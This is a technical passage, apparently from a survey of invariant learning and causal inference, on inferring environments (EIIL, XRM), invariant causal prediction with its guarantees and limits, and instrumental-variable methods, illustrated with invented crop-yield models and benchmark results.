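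H(Y | Xᵥ, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | Xᵥ) for every grouping ρ, where Xᵥ are the stable inputs, and

H(Y | Xₛ, ρ(Z)) < H(Y | Xₛ) for at least one grouping ρ, for each unstable input Xₛ.

No grouping should improve predictions from the stable inputs, but for each unstable input, at least one grouping must improve predictions from it. The first condition rules out any Z that is a direct cause or effect of the target, unless the stable inputs already contain the same information.

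When shape is the cause in the table above, knowing the environment does not change the best loss achievable using shape, but it lowers the best loss achievable using colour from 0.423 to 0.413. This difference is small, so the learner has to weight it heavily relative to predictive accuracy.

Training gives two parts of the system opposing goals. One uses only Z to search for the grouping in which separate classifiers for each group would improve most on a single shared classifier. The other adjusts the representation and the shared classifier to keep both the prediction error and that improvement low. Because the grouping can depend only on Z, it cannot sort examples by their targets unless the targets can be inferred from Z.

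Lin and colleagues prove that, under further technical assumptions, this procedure selects exactly the stable inputs when Z meets both conditions. If either condition fails, the procedure can discard a stable input or keep an unstable one. The proofs cover choosing among given inputs and learning linear features, but not general neural networks.

Their tests on real data suggest that the choice of Z matters a good deal:

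- **House prices.** They trained on houses built between 1900 and 1950 and tested on houses built between 1950 and 2000, with the year of construction as Z. The worst test error was 0.48, compared with 0.67 for pooled training and 0.68 for IRM with five hand-made groups of ten years each. Cutting a sensible variable into equal blocks was not enough to make good environments.
- **Smiling faces.** In these photographs, gender is misleadingly related to smiling. With one recorded attribute as Z, accuracy in the worst test group was 47.6%, the same as for pooled training. With four attributes it was 63.5%, and with seven 67.3%. IRM with environments based on the gender labels reached 75.0%.
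- **Land cover.** The team trained on satellite data from outside Africa and tested on Africa. Accuracy was 58.3% for pooled training, 62.5% with climate variables as Z and 66.1% with location. They attribute the weaker result to the fact that climate itself helps to predict land cover, which violates the first condition. But a method that used no auxiliary information, EIIL, reached 64.8%, so most of the gain was available without it.

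### Inferring environments from a biased model

That method is environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, introduced. It infers environments from the errors of an ordinary model:

1. Train a reference model on the merged data by pooled training, then freeze it.
2. Give every training example a probability of belonging to environment 1 rather than environment 2, starting from random values.
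3. Adjust these probabilities to make the reference model look as unstable as possible. The measure is the IRM penalty, which reflects how far each group's best rescaling of the model's output is from 1.
4. Draw a final assignment from the probabilities, and train a new model on the two groups with a method that requires environment labels.

Creager and colleagues tested it on Colored MNIST, an image dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues built for IRM. To make the target, Arjovsky and colleagues recorded whether each handwritten digit was below 5, then flipped the answer in 25% of the images. They coloured the digits so that colour agrees with the resulting target in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test set. These are the rates from the first process in the table above, with shape as the cause.

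In the merged training data, colour predicts the target better than shape does, so the reference model mostly relies on colour. The most extreme split puts the 85% of images whose colour agrees with the target in one group and the other 15% in another. Colour is then always right in the first group and always wrong in the second, while shape agrees with the target for 75% of the images in each group. A method that selects for stable relations will therefore rely on shape.

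EIIL reached 68.4% accuracy on the test set, compared with 13.8% for pooled training and 65.5% for IRM with the original labels. The gap between EIIL and IRM is about the size of the variation between runs. Still, a stronger contrast between environments may help. In *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments*, Le, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025) trained IRM on hand-made environments in which colour agreed with the target in 10% and 90% of the images. Accuracy rose to about 73%, the level of a model trained on grey images, but one of those environments had the same colour pattern as the test set, which made the test easier.

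EIIL works here because the reference model relies on the unstable feature. Creager and colleagues checked this by varying the percentage of targets they flipped. Colour agrees with the target in 85% of the merged images, so shape becomes the better predictor once fewer than 15% of the targets are flipped. When they flipped less than 10%, the reference model relied on shape, so EIIL treated shape as the unstable feature and failed, while pooled training did well. With a hand-coded reference model that used only colour, EIIL did well at every percentage tested.

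Lin and colleagues turned their counterexample into a second dataset, MCOLOR, in which colour is the cause and shape is the unstable effect. Its merged training data match those of Colored MNIST in shape, colour and target. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Uses labels | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
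| Pooled training on the stable feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL finds nearly the same split in both datasets, so it discards colour in both. Only IRM, which was given the environment labels, did well on both datasets.

The search in step 3 has another weakness. Creager and colleagues show that, for two classes, putting one class in each environment makes the reference model look as unstable as possible. Other splits reach the same maximum, including the useful split by colour agreement, so the objective does not determine which one the search finds. Splitting by class splits on the target, which makes every real cause look unstable. Lin and colleagues prove that any scheme free to assign each example separately violates their first condition, and they count EIIL as one.

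### Early stopping and the Waterbirds results

Waterbirds is a more realistic test, made of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In training, 95% of the landbirds are on land and 95% of the waterbirds are on water, while in the test set each kind of bird appears equally often on both. According to Creager and colleagues, the smallest of the four training groups is waterbirds on land, with 56 of 4,795 images.

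They passed the inferred environments to GroupDRO, a training method that minimises the loss on the group with the highest loss. Accuracy in the worst test group was 78.7%, compared with 60.3% for pooled training and 84.6% for GroupDRO with the true groups. Average accuracy was 96.9%, slightly below the 97.3% for pooled training.

The reference model worked better when Creager and colleagues stopped its training early. They suspect, much as Lopez-Paz does, that networks learn easy features such as background colour first. Pooled training eventually reached 100% accuracy on the training set, and a model that makes no errors gives little indication of which images are exceptions.

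Without labels for background, nobody can measure accuracy on waterbirds on land, so nobody can tell when it is best to stop training. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier methods on these grounds. They report that EIIL's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 78.7% to 64.5% when there are no labelled validation images for tuning. Their own pooled-training baseline, also tuned without such labels, reached 70.4%. They add that if a few labelled images are available, retraining the last layer of an ordinary network on them gives excellent results, with no need to infer environments.

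### Cross-risk minimisation

Pezeshki and colleagues propose cross-risk minimisation (XRM), which avoids early stopping by judging each image with a network that did not train on it. It works as follows:

1. Divide the training data at random into two halves and train one network on each. Every image is then "held out" for one of the two networks.
2. During training, compare each image's current label with the prediction of the network that held it out. If that network confidently predicts another class, replace the label with the predicted class some of the time. With n classes and a predicted probability p, the chance of replacement is (p − 1/n)·n/(n − 1). With two classes, a prediction made with 90% confidence changes the label 80% of the time.
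3. Repeat with different training settings, and keep the pair of networks that ends with the most changed labels.
4. Put an image in the "mistake" environment if either network misclassifies it according to its original label, and in the other environment if both are right.
5. Train a new model with GroupDRO or a similar method, with one group for each combination of class and inferred environment.

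Changing the labels deliberately makes the networks more biased. If a network has learned to associate water with waterbirds, it will classify a landbird on water as a waterbird when it was not trained on that image. The other network then trains on the image with the label "waterbird", which strengthens the same shortcut. On Waterbirds, nearly all the changed labels belonged to the two groups whose backgrounds do not match the bird type. The number of changes stabilized during training, so the stopping point did not need to be carefully timed.

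With GroupDRO, XRM's environments gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 88.0% for human labels and 71.7% when only the classes defined the groups. The results depend partly on the training method. When the team instead cut all groups to the same size before training, XRM reached 76.3% and human labels 86.7%. With a third training method, neither kind of label helped much on the camera-trap images from Beery and colleagues. Accuracy at the worst location was 38.0% for XRM's environments, 37.2% for the recorded locations and 34.6% for pooled training.

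XRM assumes that the feature a network learns most easily is the unstable one. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this assumption with four versions of Colored MNIST. Colour is easier to learn than shape in all of them, but it is the stable feature in only two.

| Shape agrees, merged data | Colour agrees, merged data | Stable feature | Pooled training | XRM with GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85% | Shape | 37% | 71% |
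| 75% | 85% | Colour | 85% | 57% |
| 85% | 75% | Shape | 67% | 82% |
| 85% | 75% | Colour | 75% | 40% |

XRM does much better than pooled training when shape is the stable feature and much worse when colour is. The first two rows have the same merged training data, as do the last two, so the analyst cannot use those data to choose between the two methods. An analyst who knows that the easy feature is a background or a hospital's marking on a scan has good reason to choose XRM, but one who is classifying fruit as ripe or unripe does not, because colour may be the best evidence.

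### Learned and rebalanced environments

A 2025 method by Le and colleagues starts with an ordinary network that has finished training, so there is no stopping point to choose. It sorts the images into eight clusters using the network's internal representation of each image just before the final layer. On Colored MNIST, 99.99% of images shared their cluster's main colour, but only 85.13% shared its main class. The images outside their cluster's main class are therefore mostly those whose colour disagrees with the target. These images form one environment. The second contains the same images plus an equal number from the main classes, so that colour agrees with the target about half the time.

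IRM trained on these two environments reached 68.0% on the standard test set, about the same as EIIL. But most of the gain came from rebalancing. Pooled training on the second environment alone reached 65.7%, compared with 16.9% on the original data. The method assumes that clusters follow the unstable feature more closely than the class. Le and colleagues expect this to hold on more complex data but tested it only on Colored MNIST. On MCOLOR, where colour is the stable feature, the same clusters would lead the method to discard it.

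Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, create environments by altering the data. The analyst supplies a family of transformations, such as rotating an image or changing how strongly colour follows the target. Each setting of the transformation, γ, counts as an environment, and the method learns a probability distribution Π over the settings while it trains the predictor. It minimises

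average loss over Π + η·(invariance penalty) + β·KL(Π ‖ Π₀),

where η and β are weights, Π₀ is a starting distribution that the analyst chooses, and KL measures how far Π has moved from it. The invariance penalty can come from IRM or from several other methods. Matymov and colleagues report better worst-case accuracy on standard benchmarks, with average accuracy that remains competitive.

With this method, the analyst needs prior knowledge to choose transformations instead of labels. For example, they must already suspect the background to supply a transformation that changes it and leaves the bird alone. EIIL and the method of Lin and colleagues search for environments where the predictor scores poorly, but this method chooses both the predictor and the environments to make the total objective small. It could therefore favour easy environments, and the KL term limits that tendency only by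 keeping Π close to the analyst's starting choice.

Matymov and colleagues also prove a guarantee for new mixtures of environments. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the new mixture is within a KL distance ρ of Π, then with high probability the expected loss is at most the average training loss plus a term for model complexity plus √(ρ/2). A distance of 0.02 adds 0.10 to the bound. A distance of 2 adds 1.00, which makes the bound uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. The distance is infinite if the new mixture includes settings to which Π assigns zero probability. When γ varies continuously, the distance is also infinite for any single fixed setting, so the guarantee covers broad mixtures of environments but not a single new hospital or climate.

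## Testing which inputs keep a stable relation to the target

With suitable environment labels, an analyst can test which inputs have a stable relation to the target. The standard method is invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters and colleagues introduced. It tests sets of inputs, because the relation between a target and one of its causes may be stable only when the model includes the other causes too. ICP then reports the inputs common to every set that passes.

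### The procedure and its guarantee

ICP assumes that some set S* of inputs determines the target in the same way in every environment. In the linear version,

Yᵉ = μ + Σ γⱼ·Xⱼᵉ + εᵉ,

where the sum runs over the inputs j in S*. The intercept μ, the coefficients γⱼ and the distribution of the noise εᵉ must be the same in every environment, and the noise must be independent of the inputs in S*. The inputs themselves may change in any way. The causal parents of the target meet these conditions if no environment intervenes on the target and no hidden variable affects both the target and its parents.

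The procedure has three steps:

1. For every subset S of the inputs, including the empty set, test at level α whether S could be such a set.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Report the inputs that all of these subsets have in common.

If the individual tests are valid, the reported set Ŝ satisfies

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

S* is one of the subsets in step 1, and its hypothesis is true, so the test rejects it with probability at most α. Whenever the test accepts S*, step 3 includes it in the intersection, so every reported input belongs to S*.

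ICP can report a false cause only if it wrongly rejects S*, because wrongly accepting another subset can only remove inputs from the intersection. ICP can therefore test thousands of subsets without correcting for their number, but its report may leave out real causes or be empty.

The same argument gives confidence intervals. For each accepted subset, the analyst computes the usual intervals for its coefficients from the pooled data and sets the coefficients of all other inputs to zero. The final interval for each input is the union of its intervals across all accepted subsets, and the true coefficients all lie within these final intervals with probability at least 1 − 2α. An input's final interval can exclude zero only if the input belongs to every accepted subset.

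### Two tests for a single subset

Peters and colleagues propose two ways to carry out step 1. One compares regression coefficients. For each environment, it fits a regression to all the others, predicts the target in the one left out, and checks whether the prediction errors are compatible with the noise and the uncertainty of the fit. The test assumes normally distributed noise and is slow on large datasets.

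The faster test fits one regression to the pooled data and compares its residuals (actual minus predicted values) across environments. For each environment, a t-test checks whether the mean residual matches the mean in the other environments, and an F-test does the same for the variance. The analyst corrects for the number of environments, doubles the smaller of the two p-values and rejects the subset of inputs if the result is below α. This test ignores the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients, but it extends easily to nonlinear and logistic regression.

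The residual test can miss a change that the coefficient test detects. In the temperature example, when each climate supplies half the data, the pooled temperature slope is 0, and the residuals have mean 0 and variance 2 in both climates. So the subset containing nutrients and temperature passes the residual test, even though the temperature slope has opposite signs in the two climates. The coefficient test would reject this subset because a slope from one climate predicts badly in the other.

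### The crop model, subset by subset

The crop model has two inputs, soil moisture (a cause of yield) and greenness (an effect of yield), so there are four subsets to test. The table shows the best weights and the residual variance in climates A and B with unlimited data.

| Inputs | Weights in A | Residual variance in A | Weights in B | Residual variance in B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
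| None | – | 2.00 | – | 5.00 | Fails |
| Moisture | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Passes |
| Greenness | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.24 | Fails |
| Moisture, greenness | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.20 | Fails |

Only moisture passes, so ICP returns moisture, even though greenness alone predicts yield more accurately in both climates.

Now suppose that moisture has variance 1 in both climates, while the effect of yield on greenness still differs. Yield then has variance 2 in both climates. The empty set passes because the distribution of yield is the same in both, and the set containing only moisture passes too. These two sets share no inputs, so ICP selects none. Yield doesn't differ between the climates, so moisture isn't needed to explain a difference. Peters and colleagues note that ICP also selects no inputs whenever there is only one environment, because the empty set then always passes.

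In the reverse case, moisture has variance 1 in one climate and 4 in the other, but the greenness coefficient c is 1 in both. Moisture alone passes. Moisture and greenness together also pass, because their weights and residual variance are the same in both climates. The empty set fails as before, and greenness alone fails because its slope is 0.67 in one climate and 0.83 in the other. The two subsets that pass share only moisture, so ICP still gives the right answer, even though greenness has the same mechanism in both climates.

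With limited data, ICP often selects no predictors because it can't rule out the empty set. If yields are normally distributed and each climate has 20 fields, a plain test at the 5% level would detect the difference between variances of 2 and 5 only about half the time. With 50 fields per climate, the test would detect the difference about 89% of the time.

Peters and colleagues prove that ICP can identify all the parents in a linear model with normal noise if there is a separate intervention on every input. A single intervention almost always reveals all the parents if it acts on a parent that every other parent directly influences and that influences no other parent. Intervening on an effect of the target can only show that the effect is not a parent. This explains why ICP identified no parents when only the greenness mechanism changed.

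### Yeast genes and college degrees

Peters and colleagues tested ICP on activity measurements for 6,170 yeast genes. One environment consisted of 160 samples of ordinary yeast, and the other consisted of 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. For each target gene, ICP searched for other genes whose activity directly affects it.

For example, the activity of the gene YMR321C varies much more among the deletion strains than among ordinary yeast, so the empty set of inputs fails the test. For a given activity of the gene YPL273W, however, the activity of YMR321C does not differ significantly between the two groups, so YPL273W passes as a possible cause.

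The team also used the deletion strains to check the results. If ICP selected gene A as a cause of gene B's activity, they looked at the strain without gene A and counted the result as correct if B's activity there fell in the lowest or highest 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. To keep this check separate from the training data, they divided the deletion strains into three blocks and, when testing a gene as a cause, left out the block containing that gene's deletion. They also left out any strain that lacked the target gene.

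Testing every subset of 6,170 genes was impossible, so the team first used a faster method to select ten candidates for each target, then used ICP to test only subsets of up to three, or 176 subsets per target. They discarded a target if none of its subsets fitted well, and kept only results that identified a single cause.

The residual test reported eight pairs that the team could check, and six were correct. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time, or less than once in eight. None of four alternative methods had more than two correct pairs among its eight highest-ranked.

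The result depended on the settings. With another method for choosing candidates, 5 of the 8 pairs were correct. When the team relaxed the requirement that some subset must fit well, the residual test found more pairs but was less accurate, with 9 of 21 correct. The coefficient test found fewer pairs under both requirements, but 3 of 4 were correct with the stricter one and 6 of 7 with the looser one. All of these success rates are well above chance, but the tests found very few of the roughly nine million pairs that could be checked. The check also counts indirect effects as correct, so it can't show whether the reported genes are direct causes.

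In simulations of 100 types of linear model, with 1,000 datasets each, ICP kept its rate of false reports at or below the intended 5%, while the other methods' rates reached 40% or more. But ICP recovered the exact set of parents more often than the other methods in only 23 of the 100 types, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a method that relies on non-normal noise. ICP is therefore a better choice when avoiding false causes matters more than finding as many causes as possible.

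In a second application, the team asked what affects whether American pupils complete a college degree. They divided 4,739 pupils according to whether they lived within 10 miles of a four-year college. This label is valid because the distance precedes the degree. Of the 8,192 possible subsets of the inputs, 1,565 passed. At 90% confidence, only two inputs had intervals that excluded zero. A higher test score made a degree more likely, and having a father without a college degree made it less likely. Nobody knows the true causes, so this example can't confirm that the method works.

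### Which sets pass

ICP's guarantee covers only the intersection of the sets that pass its test. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) describes all the sets that pass when data are unlimited. Under three conditions, these are exactly the sets that contain all of the target's causal parents and none of its descendants, the variables it affects directly or indirectly. The parents are then the smallest of these sets and also the intersection of them all.

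Larger sets pass because extra inputs can be redundant. Once the model includes all the parents, a variable that the target does not affect adds no information about the target, so including it leaves the relation unchanged. In the crop model, a field's altitude could pass together with moisture even if altitude had no effect on yield. An analyst who takes any set that passes may therefore include inputs that are not causes.

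The three conditions are:

- No environment changes the target's own mechanism.
- Every set that contains a descendant has a different relation to the target in at least two environments.
- Every set that lacks a parent also has a different relation to the target in at least two environments.

The two changed versions of the crop model each break one of the last two conditions. When the moisture variance is the same in every environment, the empty set passes the test even though it omits a parent of the target. When the greenness coefficient is the same in every environment, the set containing moisture and greenness passes even though greenness is a descendant of the target.

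These two conditions are nearly a restatement of the result, because they directly rule out every set the theorem has to exclude, and the first, with standard causal assumptions, ensures that the remaining sets pass. Patel acknowledges that the conditions are not derived from weaker assumptions about the causal graph. The theorem is useful mainly because it separates two ways environments can be uninformative.

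Patel also suggests an easier way to satisfy the third condition. It is enough, according to the paper, that for each parent some environment shifts its distribution given the other parents, provided the shift does not cancel out before reaching the target. But this is not always enough. Suppose rainfall affects soil moisture and moisture affects yield:

moisture = rainfall + noise
yield = moisture + noise

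Suppose rainfall affects moisture and moisture affects yield, each with slope 1 and independent noise of variance 1. Rainfall has variance 1 in one climate and 4 in the other, so the distributions of moisture and yield also differ between climates. Yet rainfall alone passes the test because it predicts yield with slope 1 and residual variance 2 in both climates. Moisture alone, the only direct cause of yield, also passes, so there is no single smallest passing set. ICP reports nothing because the two sets share no input. If irrigation changed the moisture noise in one climate, rainfall alone would fail and ICP would report moisture.

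Patel's simulations support the theorem when its conditions hold. In eight random models with eight inputs, the set of true parents always passed, and it still passed at least 92% of the time with an added input that the target did not affect. But accepting the parents while rejecting every smaller set requires dozens of test results to be correct at once, which happened in 38% of models with a sample size of 500 and in 88% with 2,000.

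The simulations also show that a valid test is hard to build without assuming a linear relation. Two plausible designs should have rejected the true parents in 5% of runs, but when the relation was linear, one rejected them in 49.3% of runs and the other in every run. Interventions can shift the inputs so far that the environments barely overlap, and a test that adjusts for the inputs imperfectly will then register this shift as a change in the relation. This problem is difficult to avoid because large differences between environments are what make the method informative.

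The best design wrongly rejected the parents in 6.0% to 8.7% of runs, depending on the type of relation. It rejected only 28% of the sets that added an effect of the target to the parents. Accepting the rest does little harm to ICP, because a set containing all the parents does not remove any of them from the intersection. Wrongly rejecting the parents is more serious, because ICP's guarantee depends on accepting them.

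### The cost of the search

With p inputs there are 2ᵖ subsets to test, so ten more inputs multiply the work by about a thousand. Peters and colleagues suggest testing the empty set first and stopping if it passes, since the method will then report no inputs, whichever other subsets pass. One can also limit the size of the subsets or, as in the yeast study, first choose candidate inputs with a faster method. If that faster method keeps all the target's parents with probability at least 1 − α, the reported inputs are all parents with probability at least 1 − 2α.

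A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem in general. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) considers a simplified task. The algorithm receives the exact variances and covariances of all variables in two environments, so there is no sampling error. It only has to decide whether any set of inputs has the same linear regression coefficients in both environments, with at least one nonzero coefficient.

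Finding a set of inputs whose coefficients are stable across environments is NP-hard. If an algorithm could always do this in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs (polynomial time), then every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The proof translates 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a pair of environments. The puzzle asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, and each satisfying assignment corresponds to a set of inputs with stable coefficients.

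The problem stays hard even when the environments contain enough information to determine the answer, and when every unstable set differs greatly between them. But this is a worst-case result, so many real datasets may be much easier.

One response is to assume a simpler relation. In *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*, Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023) assume that, apart from noise, the target depends on whether a set of yes-or-no rules all hold. For example, a harvest might be good only if rainfall is above one threshold and nitrogen is above another. Their algorithm adds one rule at a time. To test a rule, it takes the examples that satisfy all the earlier rules but fail the new one, and rejects the new rule if the target depends on the environment among them. It stops when the target no longer depends on the environment among the examples that satisfy every rule.

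The algorithm runs in polynomial time because it never compares all subsets of inputs. Godon and colleagues prove that, under standard causal assumptions, a list of rules meeting both criteria uses all of the target's parents and none of its effects. The list may still include irrelevant inputs, so they add a pruning step. Their theorem does not guarantee that adding the best rule at each step will always produce a list that meets the criteria.

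Gu and colleagues offer another response, which replaces the search with a penalty. Their estimator minimises

average squared error + γ·Σ wⱼ·|βⱼ|,

where βⱼ is the coefficient of input j. The weight wⱼ is larger when predictions that use input j can vary more between environments. With γ = 0 the result is the pooled regression, and with a large enough γ it is the causal one, provided the variables have a suitable simple structure. Values in between keep some of the predictive power of unstable inputs. This could suit the grower in the earlier example who expects only moderate changes in climate.

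### When the target's noise changes

ICP requires the noise in the target to have the same distribution in every environment. Suppose pests raise the variance of the yield noise in climate B from 1 to 2. Moisture still has a slope of 1 in both climates, but its residual variance is 1 in A and 2 in B, so it fails the test. The other three subsets also fail, so ICP selects no predictors.

If an assumption is wrong, the method may report no causes, which is fairly harmless, but a set containing a false cause could also pass the test. Peters and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, every reported variable would even then be a direct or indirect cause of the target, with probability at least 1 − α.

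Another version of the test allows for the target's mechanism having changed in a few unknown environments. If it may have changed in at most V of them, a subset of inputs passes when its relation to the target looks stable after leaving out some group of at most V environments. With ten environments and V = 2, each subset needs up to 56 tests. With two environments and V = 1, leaving out one environment would leave nothing to compare, so the empty set would always pass. The approach therefore needs many more environments than suspected changes.

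### Adversarial invariance learning

*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents FAIR, a method with a weaker requirement. The expected value of the target given the stable inputs must be the same in every environment, but the noise variance may differ. FAIR can also use neural networks to learn nonlinear relations.

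Training adjusts a predictor g to make the following quantity small, and a second function fᵉ for each environment to make it large:

average of (Y − g)² + γ·[(Y − g)·fᵉ − (fᵉ)²/2].

Each fᵉ may use only the inputs that g uses, and is fitted to capture any pattern in g's errors within its own environment. The best fᵉ is the difference between g and the best prediction from these inputs in that environment. The penalty equals γ times half the average squared difference, so it is zero only if g is the best prediction from its inputs in every environment.

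The results below show how the weight γ affects the choice of inputs in the crop model, assuming linear functions and unlimited data from A and B.

| Penalty weight γ | Inputs used | Error in A and B together | Error in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 6 | Moisture, greenness | 0.42 | 3.22 |
| About 6 to 21 | Greenness | 0.50 | 4.75 |
| Above 21 | Moisture | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A moderate penalty makes the predictor worse in the new climate, because greenness alone varies less between A and B than both inputs combined. Only a strong penalty makes the method switch to moisture.

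Gu and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a large enough γ, FAIR keeps all the stable inputs and removes those that would distort the prediction. Its error then shrinks at about the same rate as if the analyst had known the stable inputs from the start. Two environments can be enough, but the theorem requires that whenever adding some inputs to the stable ones would change the pooled prediction, the relation between those added inputs and the target differs between environments.

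FAIR and ICP therefore succeed in different cases. When moisture has the same variance in both climates but the greenness coefficient differs, ICP selects no inputs, while FAIR with a strong penalty selects moisture. When the greenness coefficient is the same in both climates but the variance of moisture differs, ICP selects moisture, while FAIR keeps both inputs because together they predict yield better and incur no penalty. As shown earlier, the predictor that uses both inputs does badly in climate C.

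The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible solution, but FAIR uses a form of gradient descent with an approximation for switching inputs on and off. Gu and colleagues write in their 2025 hardness paper that this method performs well in practice but has no theoretical guarantee.

### A Bayesian alternative

ICP treats a change between environments as a reason to reject a set of inputs. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) instead builds the change into a model of the data. Its method, BEIR, gives each input one of two roles. A stable input helps to determine the target and has one coefficient shared by all environments. An unstable input depends on the target and has a separate coefficient in each environment. In the crop model, BEIR should treat moisture as stable and greenness as unstable, with a greenness coefficient of 1 in climate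 A and 2 in climate B.

BEIR calculates the probability of each role given the data. An unstable role is more flexible but requires more coefficients, so it must fit the data well enough to justify the extra complexity. This balance depends on the prior settings and the number of environments.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability assigned to the correct set of stable inputs approaches 1 as the data grow. The guarantee requires linear relations with normally distributed noise, effects that are not too weak, and the same noise variance for the target in every environment. The model also treats the stable inputs as independent of one another, which would be wrong for inputs such as rainfall and soil moisture. BEIR may keep inputs that are irrelevant to the target along with the stable ones, so the team adds a standard variable-selection step to remove them.

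In one simulation, adding an environment where all the unstable relations had the opposite sign helped more than adding a copy of the first environment, even when the copy came with more data overall (100 examples in two identical environments, compared with 75 in three). Another simulation had ten inputs, two of them stable. With 50 examples per environment, BEIR found the exact stable set more often than ICP and the other methods in every setting. With 200, all the invariance methods improved substantially, while methods that pooled the data improved little. The simulated data came from linear models close to the one BEIR assumes, so its advantage could be smaller on data with nonlinear relations or strongly related causes.

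## Handling a hidden cause that affects both inputs and target

The hidden water supply in the temperature example only changed a slope. Statisticians use the term confounding when a hidden cause affects both an input and the target. *Causal Dantzig* (2017) describes ICP's assumption of no confounding as a major shortcoming.

### Why no set of inputs is stable

In a third invented example, the moisture X of a field depends on rainfall m and on the organic matter H in its soil, which nobody has measured. Organic matter holds water, and it also feeds the crop:

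X = m + H + noise
Y = X + 2H + noise

Organic matter and the two noises are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Half the fields are in a dry climate with m = 0 and half in a wet climate with m = 3. Adding a unit of water to a field raises its yield by 1, so the causal effect is 1. The equations follow an example in *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018), where the label shifts the input by 1 in either direction.

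Within each climate, moisture has variance 2 and its covariance with yield is 4, so the slope is 2. Moister fields tend to have more organic matter, which accounts for half of this slope. Fields with moisture x have organic matter of (x − m)/2 on average, so their average yield is

x + 2·(x − m)/2 = 2x − m.

The slope is the same in both climates, but at equal moisture the yield is 3 lower in the wet one. A wet-climate field that gets more rain than a dry-climate field but is no moister probably has poorer soil. Moisture therefore fails the test for a stable relation. The empty set also fails, because average yields differ between the climates. ICP therefore rejects every subset and reports no causes.

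The slopes can differ as well. If the moisture noise had variance 4 in one climate, the slope there would be 1.4, although the causal effect would still be 1.

Pooling the climates adds the variance of their average moisture, 2.25, to both the variance of moisture and its covariance with yield. The pooled slope is therefore (4 + 2.25)/(2 + 2.25), or 1.47. On the training climates, the pooled rule has an error of 4.06, compared with 5.00 for the causal rule "yield equals moisture". In a new climate with m = 10, the pooled rule's error rises to 19.56, while the causal rule's error stays at 5.00. An analyst who compared the rules only on the training data would choose the pooled rule, which is the wrong choice for this climate.

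### The label as an instrument

The environment label can still reveal the causal effect. Organic matter has the same average in both climates, so it cannot explain the difference in average yield. Average yield and average moisture both differ by 3 between the climates, so the effect of moisture is 3/3 = 1.

This calculation uses the label as an instrumental variable, or instrument. *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (2024) lists the three conditions for a valid instrument, which apply to the example as follows:

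- **Relevance.** The label is related to the input. Here, the wet climate has moister fields.
- **Exogeneity.** The label is independent of the hidden causes. Here, organic matter has the same distribution in both climates.
- **Exclusion.** The label affects the target only through the input. Here, the climate changes yield only by changing moisture.

With more complicated labels, analysts use two-stage least squares. They first predict the input from the label, then regress the target on those predictions. According to Peters and colleagues, this can identify the causal effect only if the target does not influence the input, the label shifts the input's mean, and a two-valued label is used with only one input. The last condition is needed because two climates, for example, give only one difference in average yield, which cannot determine the separate effects of moisture and temperature.

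The shift in average moisture between climates also has to be large enough to estimate the ratio precisely. With 100 fields per climate and a shift of 3, the ratio has a standard error of about 0.11. If the shift were only 0.3, the standard error would be roughly ten times as large.

Peters and colleagues also adapt ICP to hidden common causes. A subset of inputs passes if some choice of coefficients b gives the residual Y − b·X the same distribution in every environment, and the residual no longer has to be independent of the inputs. In the example, the residual's average is (1 − b)·m, which is equal in the two climates only when b = 1. The empty set fails and moisture passes, so the procedure reports moisture, where ordinary ICP reported nothing. If the label is a valid instrument, the probability of reporting a false cause remains at most α.

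This version is harder to compute, because ordinary regression does not find the right coefficients. Peters and colleagues suggest trying a grid of values, but the work grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026) avoid such searches in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* by using an optimisation technique that can rule out many subsets without testing each one. Their main model assumes no hidden common cause, but they say a different measure of invariance extends it to that case.

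The adapted test can also work when the label changes only the variance of the input. Suppose average rainfall is the same in both climates, but the moisture noise has variance 1 in one and 4 in the other. The ratio of mean differences is then 0/0. But the variance of moisture rises by 3 between the climates, and so does its covariance with yield, which gives an effect of 3/3 = 1 again. Peters and colleagues prove that such a shift can identify the effects of several inputs at once, provided it adds independent variation in every direction of the inputs.

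*Causal Dantzig* estimates causal effects from such changes in variances and covariances. It avoids the search over subsets but requires the environments to act by adding something to the variables. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb point out that it also assumes a linear model for the whole system, including the relations among the inputs.

### What the data cannot confirm about an instrument

The analyst can check relevance by comparing average moisture in the two climates. Exogeneity and exclusion are much harder to check. Suppose the wet climate is also cloudier, which lowers yields by 1.5. Average yield then differs by only 1.5 between climates, and the ratio is 0.50 instead of 1. A model with a valid label, a true effect of 0.50 and a suitable hidden cause could produce exactly the same moisture and yield data. More fields from these two climates would not help the analyst choose between the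 two models.

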